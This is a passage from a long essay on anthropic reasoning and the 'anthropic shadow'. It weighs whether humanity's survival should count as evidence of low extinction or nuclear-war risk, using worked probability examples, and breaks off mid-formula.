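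Two further models, one in which the step becomes more likely over time and one in which observers need several steps in a row, behave similarly but have a larger bias. The bias becomes serious only when early observers are almost impossible. In the multi-step model, for example, survivors should expect a 200,000-year past at an extinction rate of one in 14,000 only if observers need about 16 or more steps.

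The last model assumes that observers always take the same time to appear. If that time is 195,000 years, only the latest 5,000 years count as evidence. An extinction rate of one in 10,000 per year then has a relative likelihood of 61%, so the record can hardly rule it out.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because it requires too much certainty. At a rate of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of humans lasting 200,000 years is exp(−20), or about one in 485 million (they give one in 200 million). Anyone who thinks humans beat those odds should also accept that, with similar luck, they might have developed science early. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing of such advances does vary.

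"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" also compares its bounds with evidence that is less biased by our own survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has at most about a one in 560,000 chance of going extinct each year, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. All of this is consistent with the bounds. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres may happen every 17,000 years, which is more often than the bound of one in 87,000 per year, but most of them probably cannot kill everyone.

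Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bounds cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so they do not limit the risk from nuclear weapons. They also give only limited support to the anthropic shadow. Even when the researchers accept that the effect is real, it changes their answer by less than a factor of two in the simplest model, and it is severe only in models they find implausible.

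### Taking survival as given

All these corrections treat our survival as given before weighing the evidence. Ćirković's model excludes the 450 dead planets. Tegmark and Bostrom rescale their dates to cover only planets with observers, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate each likelihood on the condition that humans became observers.

Treating survival as given, rather than as evidence, makes an enormous difference. In the fixed-time model, observers appear after exactly 200,000 years. If survival counts as evidence, our past favours an annual extinction rate of one in 100 million over one in 10,000 by about 485 million to one. If survival is given, our past is equally likely under both rates.

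The case for the step is that observers on safe and dangerous planets will all find that their species survived, so they cannot tell from this which kind of planet they are on. Critics, including Thomas (2024) in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, reject this argument.

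## Why survival is evidence of lower risk

Suppose a researcher finds ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing about the diet, because he went looking for centenarians and would have found some even if the diet were bad for the heart. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. No centenarian in either study could have had a fatal heart attack, so that impossibility doesn't explain why the first study's evidence is weak.

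In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas uses the two studies to warn against treating humanity's survival as a simple case of survivorship bias. He argues that our survival is ordinary evidence of low risk, and that people should estimate a catastrophe's rate from its record just as they would estimate a coin's bias from a series of flips.

### A long record on a dangerous planet

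Thomas's main example, Supervolcano, extends Ćirković's model. One person lives in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance *P* of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability *Q*. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, knows *Q* and learns from the rocks how often eruptions have happened. He wants to know *P*.

According to Thomas, the long survival of life suggests that *P* is low. But given that life survived, the frequency of eruptions in the rocks suggests that *P* is higher than that frequency. Thomas claims that these two effects cancel, so with a long enough record Jack should be confident that *P* is close to the frequency he observed.

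We can see how the effects cancel by counting planets. Suppose *Q* is still 0.1 and Jack finds one eruption in 11 generations. Suppose also that there are a million planets where the true chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 per generation, and a million where it is 1 in 2. The chance that life gets through one generation is 1 − *P* + *PQ*, or about 0.918 on the safer planets and 0.55 on the dangerous ones.

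| | Chance of eruption 1 in 11 | Chance of eruption 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited after 11 generations | 391,034 | 1,393 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one eruption in the record | 38,554 | 537 |

Nearly all the dangerous planets are dead, so the odds are 281 to 1 that an inhabited planet is the safer kind. If Jack finds exactly one eruption in his planet's record, that favours the dangerous kind by about 3.9 to 1, because 39% of inhabited dangerous planets have exactly one, against 10% of inhabited safer ones. Combining the two gives odds of 72 to 1 in favour of the safer kind.

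Jack would have got the same 72 to 1 without considering survival. The chance of exactly one eruption in 11 generations is 38.6% when *P* is 1 in 11 and 0.54% when it is 1 in 2, a ratio of about 72.

Someone who already knows that *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1 can use Ćirković's factor of 5.5 to work out that survivors will find eruptions in only 1 generation in 11. The factor doesn't answer Jack's question, because he knows the record and is trying to find *P*. If he multiplied 1 in 11 by 5.5, he would get 0.5, which the table shows to be 72 times less likely than 1 in 11.

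A longer record does not strengthen the case for the correction. With ten eruptions in 110 generations, the frequency among survivors favours *P* = 0.5 over 1 in 11 by more than 800,000 to 1. But the evidence from survival grows faster as the record lengthens, and the combined odds in favour of 1 in 11 are over a billion billion to 1.

Thomas calls this mistake base-rate neglect, which means judging evidence without asking how common each possibility was to begin with. He gives the example of a medical test that misses only 1% of cases. A negative result is strong evidence that a patient is healthy. But in a ward where 990 out of 1,000 people have the disease, about ten sick patients will test negative along with the ten healthy ones, so someone who tests negative is still about 50% likely to be ill. In the volcano case, the neglected base rate is that most survivors live on safe planets.

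Thomas says he finds the exact position of Ćirković and colleagues hard to determine, partly because they do not clearly distinguish the chance of an eruption from an estimate of that chance.

Thomas applies the same reasoning to eruptions that nobody can survive. Jack then knows without looking that there have been none, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that such a record deserves no confidence. A common comparison is with someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and learns nothing about small fish by catching none. Thomas replies that this depends on where the net came from. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in that pond, its large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Jack's presence in a late generation is likewise evidence about the volcano, because people rarely last that long on dangerous planets. Jack should believe that *P* is close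 to zero, just as he would believe that a coin rarely lands heads after seeing 1,000 tails in a row.

### From a coin to a volcano

Believers in the anthropic shadow can accept all this about coins but deny that it applies to their own survival. Thomas therefore starts with the coin case and adds one complication at a time until it becomes the volcano case, arguing that none of the complications changes the answer.

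He begins with Jacob, who flips a coin to find its bias. If Jacob flips it enough times and 40% of the flips land heads, he should be confident that the chance of heads is about 40%.

Jacob also has a dog, Gemma, who sometimes barks when she sees heads. Her barking represents a fatal eruption. Gemma never barks, which is more likely if the coin rarely lands heads. But Jacob has already counted the heads, so her silence gives him no further evidence about the coin's bias. If each of *k* heads had a chance *Q* of leaving her quiet, the probability of silence is *Q*^*k*, whatever the bias.

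Toby Crisford had published a similar argument two years earlier in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). He imagines a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone, but each has some chance of turning the sky permanently from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue. Across many such planets, people with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest, just as survivors of deadly catastrophes have. But anyone who has counted the catastrophes can ignore the colour of the sky when estimating their rate.

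Crisford explains this by factoring the probability of the evidence in two ways. It equals the chance of that number of catastrophes multiplied by the chance of a blue sky given that number, and only the first factor depends on the rate. It also equals the chance of a blue sky multiplied by the chance of that number of catastrophes given a blue sky, and both of these factors depend on the rate. The chance of a blue sky favours low rates, and the other factor favours higher ones. The anthropic shadow argument uses only the factor that favours higher rates.

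Thomas next considers Jill, a Martian who lives at the same time as Jack and studies the Earth from a distance. Mars has no volcanoes that threaten life. Unlike Gemma's barking, eruptions affect how many people there will ever be. Thomas thinks that this makes no difference, because we can use a coin toss to estimate the coin's bias without asking how many people the toss will lead to. He regards this step as the most open to dispute.

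The remaining difference between Jill and Jack is that Jill would still exist if an eruption had wiped out life on Earth, so she, unlike Jack, could have discovered a fatal eruption. But both can know all the same facts about history, including how the volcano works, how often it has erupted, and that Jack and Jill both exist in their own generations. Before looking at any evidence, Jack did not know that Earth would have inhabitants so late, or that he was not Jill.

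The only thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is "I am Jack". Given the evidence they share, each of them must be either Jack or Jill, and Thomas holds that these possibilities are equally likely whatever *P* is. Learning which one you are therefore gives you no evidence about the volcano. If a Martian could conclude from the Earth's long history that its volcanoes are fairly safe, people on Earth can too.

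### When the hazard changes how many people there are

Reasoning under both SSA and SIA takes the number of observers into account, so either might still produce an anthropic shadow when a hazard changes that number. In July 2023, Jessica Taylor tested this with an invented history of the Cold War.

Taylor's model has one inhabited world, which is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. Independently, the world has a 50% chance of having a cold war. A cold war would have a 99% chance of ending the species in the dangerous world and a 10% chance in the safe one. A billion people live before the time when a cold war could happen, and another billion live after it unless everyone has died. What should somebody conclude after learning that a cold war happened and that they live after it?

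Under SSA, the dangerous world starts with a probability of 50%. It survives a cold war 1% of the time, and the safe world survives 90% of the time. If either world survives, half of all its people live afterwards. The odds for someone living then are therefore 90 to 1 in favour of the safe world, so the probability of the dangerous one falls to 1.1%.

SIA begins at 43.6%, because dangerous worlds contain fewer people on average, but it also ends at 1.1%. Once the person knows that the species survived, every remaining possibility contains two billion people, so the rules give the same answer. Someone who thought that survival was no evidence would have stayed at 50%.

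The economist Philip Trammell gave a smaller example in 2024, in a forum discussion of Thomas's paper. Suppose a world lasts at most two years and has one observer each year. The chance of extinction at the end of the first year is 1/2 if the world is dangerous and 1/10 if it is safer, and both kinds are equally likely. If you find yourself in the second year, how likely is your world to be the dangerous kind?

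Out of 1,000 worlds of each kind, 500 dangerous ones and 900 safer ones reach the second year. A world that reaches the second year therefore has a 500/1,400 chance of being dangerous, which is 5/14, or about 36%. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) both give this probability, although SSA starts from 1/2 and SIA from 15/34.

SSA and SIA no longer agree if the world might last a third year. An observer in the second year then gives the dangerous world a probability of about 40% under SSA and still 5/14 under SIA. SSA gives the higher figure because of the Doomsday Argument, which holds that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think, since we would be unusually early humans if it had a long future. This is a reason to worry about the future, but it does not cancel the evidence from the past, because surviving the first year lowers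 the probability of the dangerous world under both rules.

### Acting on a survivor's estimate

Will Howard, another commenter in the same discussion, first thought the argument would lead people into bad decisions. He described a game in which each player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and puts it back, and a player who draws a red ball is eliminated. At some point the survivors must choose between drawing again and accepting a fixed 10% risk of elimination. Every survivor has seen only green balls, however dangerous the jar, so Howard expected them to be overconfident and draw when they should not.

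The next day, Howard wrote a program to simulate the game and changed his mind. In the cases he tried, the players who updated in the ordinary way did best, though he had not proved there were no exceptions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 players have jars with 2% red balls and 1,000 have jars with 20%, and nobody knows which kind they have. Drawing a red ball eliminates a player. Before the game, the average risk from one draw is 11%, so a fixed 10% risk looks slightly better. After ten rounds of drawing, about 817 players with the safer jars remain and 107 with the more dangerous ones. If all of them draw again, about 38 lose, compared with about 92 if they ignore their survival and choose the fixed risk.

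The 107 players with dangerous jars do worse by drawing, but they can't tell that their jars are dangerous. If every player distrusted survival, the group as a whole would lose more than these 107 would save.

In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2024) explains why people's intuitions about survival conflict. Dynomight imagines a dinner party at which each guest must take a revolver from a box and pull the trigger. In one version, half of the revolvers are empty and half are fully loaded, so a guest who survives knows that theirs is empty. In the other, every revolver has bullets in three of its six chambers, so a guest who survives has learned nothing about the gun. The guests risk death in both versions, but their survival is evidence about the gun only if they were unsure which kind they had.

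How much survival should lower an estimate of risk depends on how certain the estimate was. A forecaster in 1962 might have put the chance of nuclear war at about 1% a year. If that was the average of a wide range of possibilities, Dynomight calculates that 62 years without nuclear war should lower it to 0.637%. If the forecaster was almost certain of the 1% figure, the estimate falls only to 0.986%. So someone who had strong reasons to worry can reasonably remain nearly as worried after a long peace. Dynomight compares this with juggling chainsaws for a few months without an accident, which we are still right to think dangerous because we already knew a lot about chainsaws.

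### The two published estimates

Thomas applies the same criticism to the study by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who estimated the natural extinction rate from 200,000 years of human survival. They worried that any species able to do the calculation must already have a long past. Thomas replies that even if this is true, we did not know it in advance. Biologists and historians had to discover that humans take a long time to develop science. He argues that this discovery, together with the fact that we have developed science, is good evidence that the extinction rate is low.

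He objects that their mathematics takes it as given that humans became observers, which is itself evidence about the rate. We also have more specific evidence than the study used, because we know that humans have survived for 200,000 years and became observers within that time.

The probability of this full evidence is the product of two parts:

(chance of surviving 200,000 years) × (chance that observers have appeared by then, given survival).

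For a constant extinction rate μ, the first part is exp(−200,000μ), the likelihood the researchers used before making any correction. The second part depends on how quickly intelligence and science develop. Thomas assumes, as the researchers did, that this second part does not depend on μ, so it multiplies the likelihood of every extinction rate by the same number and does not affect how the rates compare.

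In the model where observers always appear after 195,000 years, the adjusted calculation counted only the last 5,000 years, which humanity had a 61% chance of surviving at an extinction rate of one in 10,000 per year. But the chance of surviving the first 195,000 years at that rate is about one in 294 million. Multiplying the two gives the original answer of one in 485 million. The bound on the extinction rate also returns to one in 14,000 per year, instead of rising to one in 12,000.

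The cancellation would fail for a hazard that also affects how soon observers appear. If mass extinctions cleared the way for animals like us, their rate would affect both parts of the product, and a forecaster would have to model that connection. Even then, the correction would be needed because of how evolution happened, not because we can't observe our own extinction.

Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate for vacuum decay changes in the same way. They took the existence of observers as given and used only the Earth's late formation as evidence. Thomas uses the full 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang without vacuum decay in our region. If vacuum decay strikes once every τ years on average, the likelihood of seeing none in that time is proportional to exp(−13.7 billion/τ). At the 95% level, the average time between catastrophes is then at least about 4.5 billion years, up from 2.5 billion.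 Tegmark and Bostrom's most cautious bound rises from 1.1 billion years to about 2 billion. They left out evidence of safety to avoid the anthropic shadow, so their upper limit on the risk was nearly twice as high as it needed to be.

### Would a nuclear war leave observers?

Taylor's Cold War example assumes that a nuclear war kills everyone, but a real one probably would not. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with noticing that this creates a further problem for the shadow argument. If nuclear wars were likely and usually left survivors, most people would live in a world where one had already happened. We should then expect to find evidence of past nuclear wars, such as ruins and mass graves, but we find none apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

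Suppose a dangerous world has a 5% chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war, and a war reduces the later population by a third. Out of 1,000 such worlds, about 50 would have a quiet past, and they would contain about 7% of the people alive at the end. Someone in a dangerous world should therefore be surprised to see a quiet past, even if they think of themselves as a random survivor.

The strength of this argument depends on how many people a nuclear war would leave alive. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation reports that he and two colleagues concluded that some people would probably survive even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads went off. They reasoned that the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

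Other researchers are less confident. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) interviewed the Earth scientists Brian Toon and Alan Robock, whose book *Earth in Flames* compares the extinction of the dinosaurs with the possible extinction of humans in a nuclear war. The main danger is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* predicts that a large war would starve most people, and questions whether the few survivors could live in a poisoned environment. It also acknowledges that nobody can know whether such a war would cause extinction without fighting one.

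The US National Academies reviewed the research on these climate effects in June 2025 at the request of Congress. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) describes scientists as divided. A United Nations panel is also studying the subject and will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

Forecasters can decide how to treat the quiet record before these scientists agree. If a nuclear war would leave many survivors, there is little shadow to correct for. If it would leave none, the quiet years still count as evidence under Thomas's argument. In the earlier example with two possible hazard rates, 0.1% and 1% a year, ordinary updating on 81 quiet years gave a 0.39% chance of war next year, while treating survival as given left it at 0.55%. Thomas's argument supports the 0.39% estimate even for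 a war that kills everyone.

### When belief should match a known chance

Thomas's argument depends on a premise that he expects some readers to reject. If you know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should normally be 50% confident of heads. David Lewis named this the Principal Principle. The disagreement is about whether to apply it before or after taking into account who you are.

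In the earlier example, a fair coin creates 10 people on heads and 100 on tails. You cannot be 50% confident of heads both before and after learning that you are number 7, so it matters when you apply the rule. Applying it before you know your number gives SSA's answers, and applying it afterward gives SIA's.

Thomas applies the rule to people who already know who they are. Nobody ever has no idea who, where or when they are, so he sees no reason to let that situation determine how we reason about ordinary chances. Applying the rule before people know who they are also has odd consequences. Suppose a government will settle another planet only if a fair coin lands heads. Heads would lead to many more people, so anyone who reasoned this way should expect tails before the toss, with no evidence that the coin is unfair.

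Thomas (2021) defends this choice at length in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*. But the simple rule can fail for statements containing words such as "I" and "this". In his example, a coin toss sends twins, Carlos and Ramon, to separate dark sheds, where they forget which twin they are. Each is certain that he is in "this shed", although the coin had only a 1/2 chance of sending him there.

Restricting the rule to statements without words like "I" would exclude much everyday evidence, even "I am sitting down." The restricted rule would work only for someone who knew nothing about their own situation. Thomas therefore proposes a version for people whose evidence determines a single place and time for them in each world they think possible. His version also blocks the Doomsday Argument.

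Rejecting Thomas's premise is not enough to bring back the anthropic shadow. Someone who uses SSA instead may accept the Doomsday Argument and become more pessimistic about the future, as in Trammell's three-year example. But even in that example, surviving the first year lowers the probability of the dangerous world from 50% to 40%. To keep it at 50%, they would also need an unusual view about which observers belong in the reference class.

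## When a correction for survival could still be right

The evidence from survival and the bias in a survivor's record cancel each other out, as Crisford showed with the example of a blue sky and Thomas with that of a quiet dog. Anyone who wants to keep the correction for survival has to explain why human survival is different from these examples.

### Taking survival as certain

Jonas Moss tried to do this in a comment on *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He compared us to worms that cannot live under a green sky and so only ever see a blue one, while an observer with a bird's-eye view sees every planet, including those where the sky has turned green. He argued that our likelihoods should therefore take survival as given. His formula takes the one Ćirković and colleagues used for the chance of going through a given number of disasters and surviving them all, and divides it by the chance of surviving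 at all. A high rate of disasters then no longer counts against a hypothesis for making survival improbable. For Jack, who found one eruption in 11 generations, the division changes the odds from 72 to 1 that his planet is the safer kind to 3.9 to 1 that it is the dangerous kind.

Moss defended this by imagining someone outside the universe who offers to show you a world but keeps drawing new ones until one has a blue sky. You would learn nothing from the colour of that sky. That is correct, and it is why the researcher who went looking for centenarians learned nothing about their diet. Crisford replied that our case is very different, especially if there is only one world. In that case there was only one draw, and it could have produced a world with nobody in it.

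Crisford then proposed a bet. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. You must play again, but you may swap guns. If surviving were no evidence about which gun you had picked, you would not care whether you kept it or swapped, and you would swap for a small bribe.

If a million people play this game, about 500,000 survive the first shot, and all but 500 of them are holding the safer gun. About 499,000 survive the second shot if they all keep their guns, compared with about 1,000 if they all swap.

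Moss at first thought it obvious that a survivor learns nothing about the gun, but this bet changed Moss's mind. Someone who treats survival as certain when estimating the danger, but as uncertain when deciding what to do, reasons incoherently. Someone who treats it as certain both times has to give a future green sky a probability of zero, and so cannot describe the danger ahead. Moss was still uncomfortable with "pretending we could have observed non-existence", but the original comment now opens with a note that Moss no longer endorses it.

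### Many inhabited planets

Crisford thought the correction was more likely to be right if there are very many inhabited planets. In the forum discussion of Thomas's paper, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the appeal of this idea. If 99.9% of planets could not support life, it would seem an amazing coincidence that we live on one that can, except that nobody could live on the others. By the same reasoning, our existence might also explain why our past has been quiet.

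Philip Trammell answered that the two cases point in the same direction. We can infer from our long survival that this planet is hospitable, both in its atmosphere and in how rarely its volcanoes erupt. We can infer little about other planets, but the forecast is about this one.

The explanation for our habitable planet also depends on treating existence as evidence. Baxter (2026) argues in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* that if life is extremely rare, it would be surprising for a single history of the universe to contain it, but not for one among a great many. Baxter accepts that this supports many histories only if life's existence is legitimate evidence. Someone who thinks existence is never surprising has no coincidence to explain, and so no reason to bring in other worlds. Baxter also points out that many histories can explain only luck that varies between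 them. If they all follow the same physical laws, they cannot explain why those laws permit life. For the same reason, many planets could make an escape from volcanoes unsurprising, but explaining an escape from vacuum decay would require many universes.

To see how the correction can return, suppose the universe has a million planets like Jack's, with one person in each generation. All of them have the same chance of an eruption per generation, but nobody knows whether it is 1 in 11 or 1 in 2. Even if it is 1 in 2, people still live on more than a thousand planets after 11 generations, so somebody's survival is no longer evidence for either chance.

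Under SSA, if you count yourself as a random draw from only the people of the eleventh generation, a record with one eruption favours the dangerous universe by 3.9 to 1, exactly as in Moss's formula. The answer changes if you count yourself among a larger group.

| Rule and reference class | Odds after finding one eruption in 11 generations |
|---|---|
| SSA, eleventh generation only | 3.9 to 1 for the dangerous universe |
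| SSA, everyone up to the eleventh generation | 12.8 to 1 for the safer universe |
| SSA, everyone who ever lives | 7.8 to 1 for the safer universe |
| SIA | 72 to 1 for the safer universe |

Crisford describes the SSA results as the ordinary estimate plus the Doomsday Argument, because SSA lowers the probability of the safer universe, since that universe has more people in it. The reduction is large enough to reverse the conclusion only when the reference class leaves out everyone at an earlier or later stage.

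Crisford objects that this class is arbitrary and that it is unclear how to define it outside a toy model. It has to include aliens, so "the same stage" might mean 4.5 billion years after a planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after someone first used language. Bostrom rejected the Doomsday Argument because it works only with a particular, very inclusive reference class. Crisford applies the same test to the anthropic shadow, which fails because it needs a very exclusive one. Trammell described the principle behind the correction as first picking a time at random, then picking among the worlds that have an observer at that time. He doubted that anyone endorses it.

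The defence also works only if every planet shares the same unknown hazard. If half the planets in one universe were safer and half were dangerous, nearly all the survivors would be on the safer ones. Even the narrowest class in the table would then give odds of 72 to 1 in favour of safety.

### Which facts belong in the prior

Brewer and colleagues offer a way to keep track of this. Their framework, Full Indexical Conditioning, takes as evidence both that a particular person exists, with all their memories, and that a random draw from all observers picked that person. The likelihood is

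(chance that the person exists) × (chance that the draw picks them, given that they exist).

Imagine that Alice, who is Welsh, wants to estimate populations. The chance that someone exactly like her exists is proportional to the number of Welsh people. The chance that she is the person drawn from her reference class is one divided by the number of people in it. The product is proportional to the Welsh share of the class. If she widens the class from Wales and the United States to the United Kingdom and North America, that share becomes the British share of the class times the Welsh share of Britain. Her evidence bears on both, but her conclusion about the Welsh share of Britain does not depend on how wide the class is. If she includes only herself, however, she divides by one, and she will favour theories with more people, as SIA does.

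Brewer and colleagues also use the framework to settle a disagreement about how easily life begins. Life appeared on Earth within roughly 500 million years of the planet's formation, and earlier studies had used different likelihoods for this fact. They find that none of these likelihoods is wrong, because each treats different facts as already known. The full likelihood multiplies the chance that anybody exists anywhere, the chance of living as late as we do, and the chance that life began when it did, given how late we live. A researcher may use only the last factor, but then the prior has to include the other two.

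Brewer and colleagues do not discuss the anthropic shadow, but we can apply the same three factors to the universe of a million planets, using everyone who ever lives as the reference class:

- Somebody is practically certain to exist in either universe, so the first factor favours neither.
- About 3.5% of all people live in the eleventh generation in the safer universe, and 0.11% in the dangerous one. Living that late favours the safer universe by 31 to 1.
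- Given that they live in the eleventh generation, finding exactly one eruption favours the dangerous universe by 3.9 to 1.

The product is 7.8 to 1 for the safer universe. The correction uses only the last factor, with a prior that leaves out the 31 to 1. Restricting the reference class to the eleventh generation hides this omission, because everyone in the class lives equally late. By the standard of Brewer and colleagues, that class is too small for a question about how many planets last that long. But their claim that reference classes make no difference is too strong for this example, because the two larger classes give 12.8 to 1 and 7.8 to 1.

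### A danger that every planet shares

Under SIA, the correction disappears because we are more likely to live in a world with many survivors than in one with few. Turchin, writing in 2022 with two anonymous co-authors, accepts part of this. He imagines a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core that explodes at random, with a half-life of 100 million years. The chance that the Earth would have escaped for 4.5 billion years is 1 in 2^45, or about one in 35 trillion. If the half-life is 200 million years in another universe, that universe has about six million times as many surviving planets, and we should expect to be there. (Turchin gives 500 million, but 2^22.5 is about six million.)

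He replies that some dangers may be part of what makes a planet habitable. A giant impact probably created the Moon, comets may have brought the Earth's water, and an asteroid made room for mammals. If so, every planet with intelligent life is at risk from impacts, and there is no safer kind of planet for us to be on. Turchin calls this a baseline shadow.

He adds that risky planets may be more common than safe ones. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving and ten others are certain to survive, about 100 risky planets will still be inhabited. Someone alive today is then ten times as likely to be on a risky planet as on a safe one.

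The arithmetic is right, but it follows from ordinary updating. The odds started at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a risky planet, and survival reduced them to 10 to 1. The probability of being on a risky planet therefore fell from 99.9% to 91%, which is still high because the prior was so high. If astronomers learn that most habitable planets are dangerous, forecasters should begin with a high estimate of the risk, but they have no reason to ignore survival when they update it. A baseline that every planet shares does not change this either, unless forecasters already know how high it is, in which case they don't need the record to estimate it.

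Turchin also proposes a narrow reference class that includes only people who can understand the idea of an anthropic shadow. He thinks such people have existed in any number for only about 50 years. This is his answer to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whose bounds on natural extinction relied on the possibility of much earlier observers.

Even with this class, the years without a nuclear war are still evidence about the risk. Turchin, one of the shadow's main defenders, treats a nuclear war as equivalent to the extinction of these people, because it would destroy the main universities. He still thinks the quiet years are evidence against the highest estimates of the risk, because if nuclear wars typically came after 10 years, we would be unlikely to be 75 years into the nuclear age without one. He thinks a typical wait of 100 years fits better. He also doubts a wait of 1,000 years, because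 we would then be surprisingly early, which is the Doomsday Argument again.

### Choosing a rule before the danger

Crisford's bet is persuasive partly because the player was alive before the first shot. In 2023 Christopher King turned this into a general argument that the anthropic shadow is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that someone who believes in it would choose in advance for their future self not to use it.

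Suppose you are choosing a rule for your future self to follow. In a second version of the case, wherever you would have died, you still exist but can do nothing, and you value this exactly as much as being dead. Any rule has the same effects on the world in both versions, so the best rule must be the same. In the second version you exist whatever happens, so there is no selection to correct for, and the best rule in both is ordinary updating.

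King's example is a coin with sides marked zero and one. It is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero. Before each toss, you state the probability of a one. Your friend Timmy then gets 1,000 cookies, minus 1,000 times the square of your error. If the coin lands on one, you die, but Timmy keeps the cookies.

After seven zeros, someone who believes in the anthropic shadow thinks nothing has changed and still says 25%. Ordinary updating gives 1 in 258. Someone choosing a rule before the game would pick 1 in 258, because saying 25% after seven zeros would lose Timmy about 30 cookies on average, calculated from the start of the game.

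King would count it in the shadow's favour if people who applied it to personal risks, such as car crashes, made better decisions than people who did not. King expects them to make worse ones. But King concedes that nobody alive today could have chosen a rule before the dangers that came before their birth, which for most people include the early Cold War.

That gap leaves room for disagreement about how to score the bets. In the universe of a million planets, suppose everyone in the eleventh generation with one eruption in their record bets on the same answer. About 38,600 people win if they bet on the safer universe and are right, and about 540 win if they bet on the dangerous one and are right. Ordinary updating is therefore better if we count winners. But the 540 are 39% of their universe's eleventh generation, while the 38,600 are only 10% of theirs, so someone who cares about the share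 of people who win would prefer the correction. The number of people seems the better measure for a forecaster trying to save lives.

### Games that end when you lose

A later reply to King defends the shadow with a game in which nobody dies. A revolver has six chambers, and somebody has loaded between one and five of them. You spin the drum and fire at an antique vase. An empty chamber pays a reward *R* and lets you fire again, while a loaded one destroys the vase and ends the game. You can stop at any time and keep the vase, which is worth *V*. With *n* loaded chambers, playing until the vase breaks earns an average of

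*R*(6 − *n*)/*n*.

If *R* is $100, this is $500 with one loaded chamber, $200 with two, $100 with three, $50 with four and $20 with five. If each number is equally likely, the average is $174, so a player should keep firing at a vase worth $150, although that is a mistake if three or more chambers are loaded. The player can't discover the mistake in time, because anyone still playing has seen only empty chambers, and each one makes the gun look safer.

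The reply is right that surviving will never persuade this player to stop, but its conclusion that the player should not update at all does not follow. One commenter pointed out that someone who was forced to play a few rounds and survived might have a reason to continue.

Suppose the vase is worth $200 and the player has to fire once before choosing. Before that shot, playing is worth $174, so it is better to keep the vase. Out of 30 games, six with each number of loaded chambers, the vase survives the first shot in 15 on average. If those 15 players stop, they keep vases worth $3,000 in total. If they all keep firing, they earn $3,720 in total on average. A player who ignores the vase's survival would therefore stop and earn less on average. Humanity is closer to the player who had to fire, because it never chose to face its past dangers.

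In a second version of the game, half the chambers are loaded, but an unknown share of the bullets are blanks, which represent close calls. The reply again takes survival as given, and it treats a run with few blanks as evidence that most of the bullets are real. After ten empty chambers in a row, its estimate of the share of blanks is only about 12%.

But half the chambers are empty whatever share of the bullets are blanks. The chance of ten empty chambers in a row is therefore always 1 in 1,024, and seeing them is no evidence about the share of blanks. If every share was equally likely to begin with, then among players who see ten empty chambers, an average of 50% of the bullets are blanks. Their next shot has a 25% chance of breaking the vase, whereas the reply's method implies 44%.

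The method does have one advantage. If exactly half the bullets are blanks, players who last a long time will see a blank about once in three shots. With ten blanks in 30 shots, the method's most likely value is 50%, which is right for them, while ordinary updating gives an average of 92%. However, only about one in 5,600 players with such a gun would last 30 shots, while players whose bullets were all blanks would always last. Among everyone who survives 30 shots with ten blanks, 92% is the correct average. The correction gives the right answer to the few who were in great danger and got lucky, but misleads everyone else.

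### What a forecaster should declare

A forecaster who wants to correct a record for survival should first state four things:

1. The event would have left nobody, or almost nobody, to keep the record.
2. The prior already includes the fact of survival, or it does not. If it does not, the likelihood should not take survival as given.
3. So many other planets or civilisations have faced the same hazard, at the same unknown rate, that some would have survived whatever the rate was.
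4. The reference class contains only observers at our own stage of history. The forecaster should define that stage in a way that would apply to other planets, and give a reason for leaving everyone else out.

For nuclear use, or a war that leaves many survivors, the correction fails on the first point. For a war that kills everyone, the correction would need many other nuclear-armed civilisations with the same hazard rate as ours, and nobody has found one. The forecaster should therefore use the 81 quiet years without a correction.

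Someone who still disagrees can report both figures, which were 0.39% and 0.55% in the earlier example with two hazard rates. But a quiet record of any length leaves the second, corrected figure unchanged, so a forecaster who uses it depends entirely on having chosen a good prior.

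## Estimating the chance of something that has not happened

A forecaster who accepts the years without a nuclear attack since 1945 as ordinary evidence still has to estimate a rate from them. There had still been no attack by November 2026, when headlines on Newsweek's *Nuclear weapons* page discussed what an American nuclear strike on Iran could look like, but none reported one. Dividing zero attacks by the number of years gives a rate of zero, so forecasters need a better rule.

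### Three rules for a row of zeros

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started from a uniform prior, which makes every yearly chance *p* between 0 and 1 equally probable. After *n* quiet years the likelihood of each *p* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of an event next year is the average of *p* under the posterior:

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

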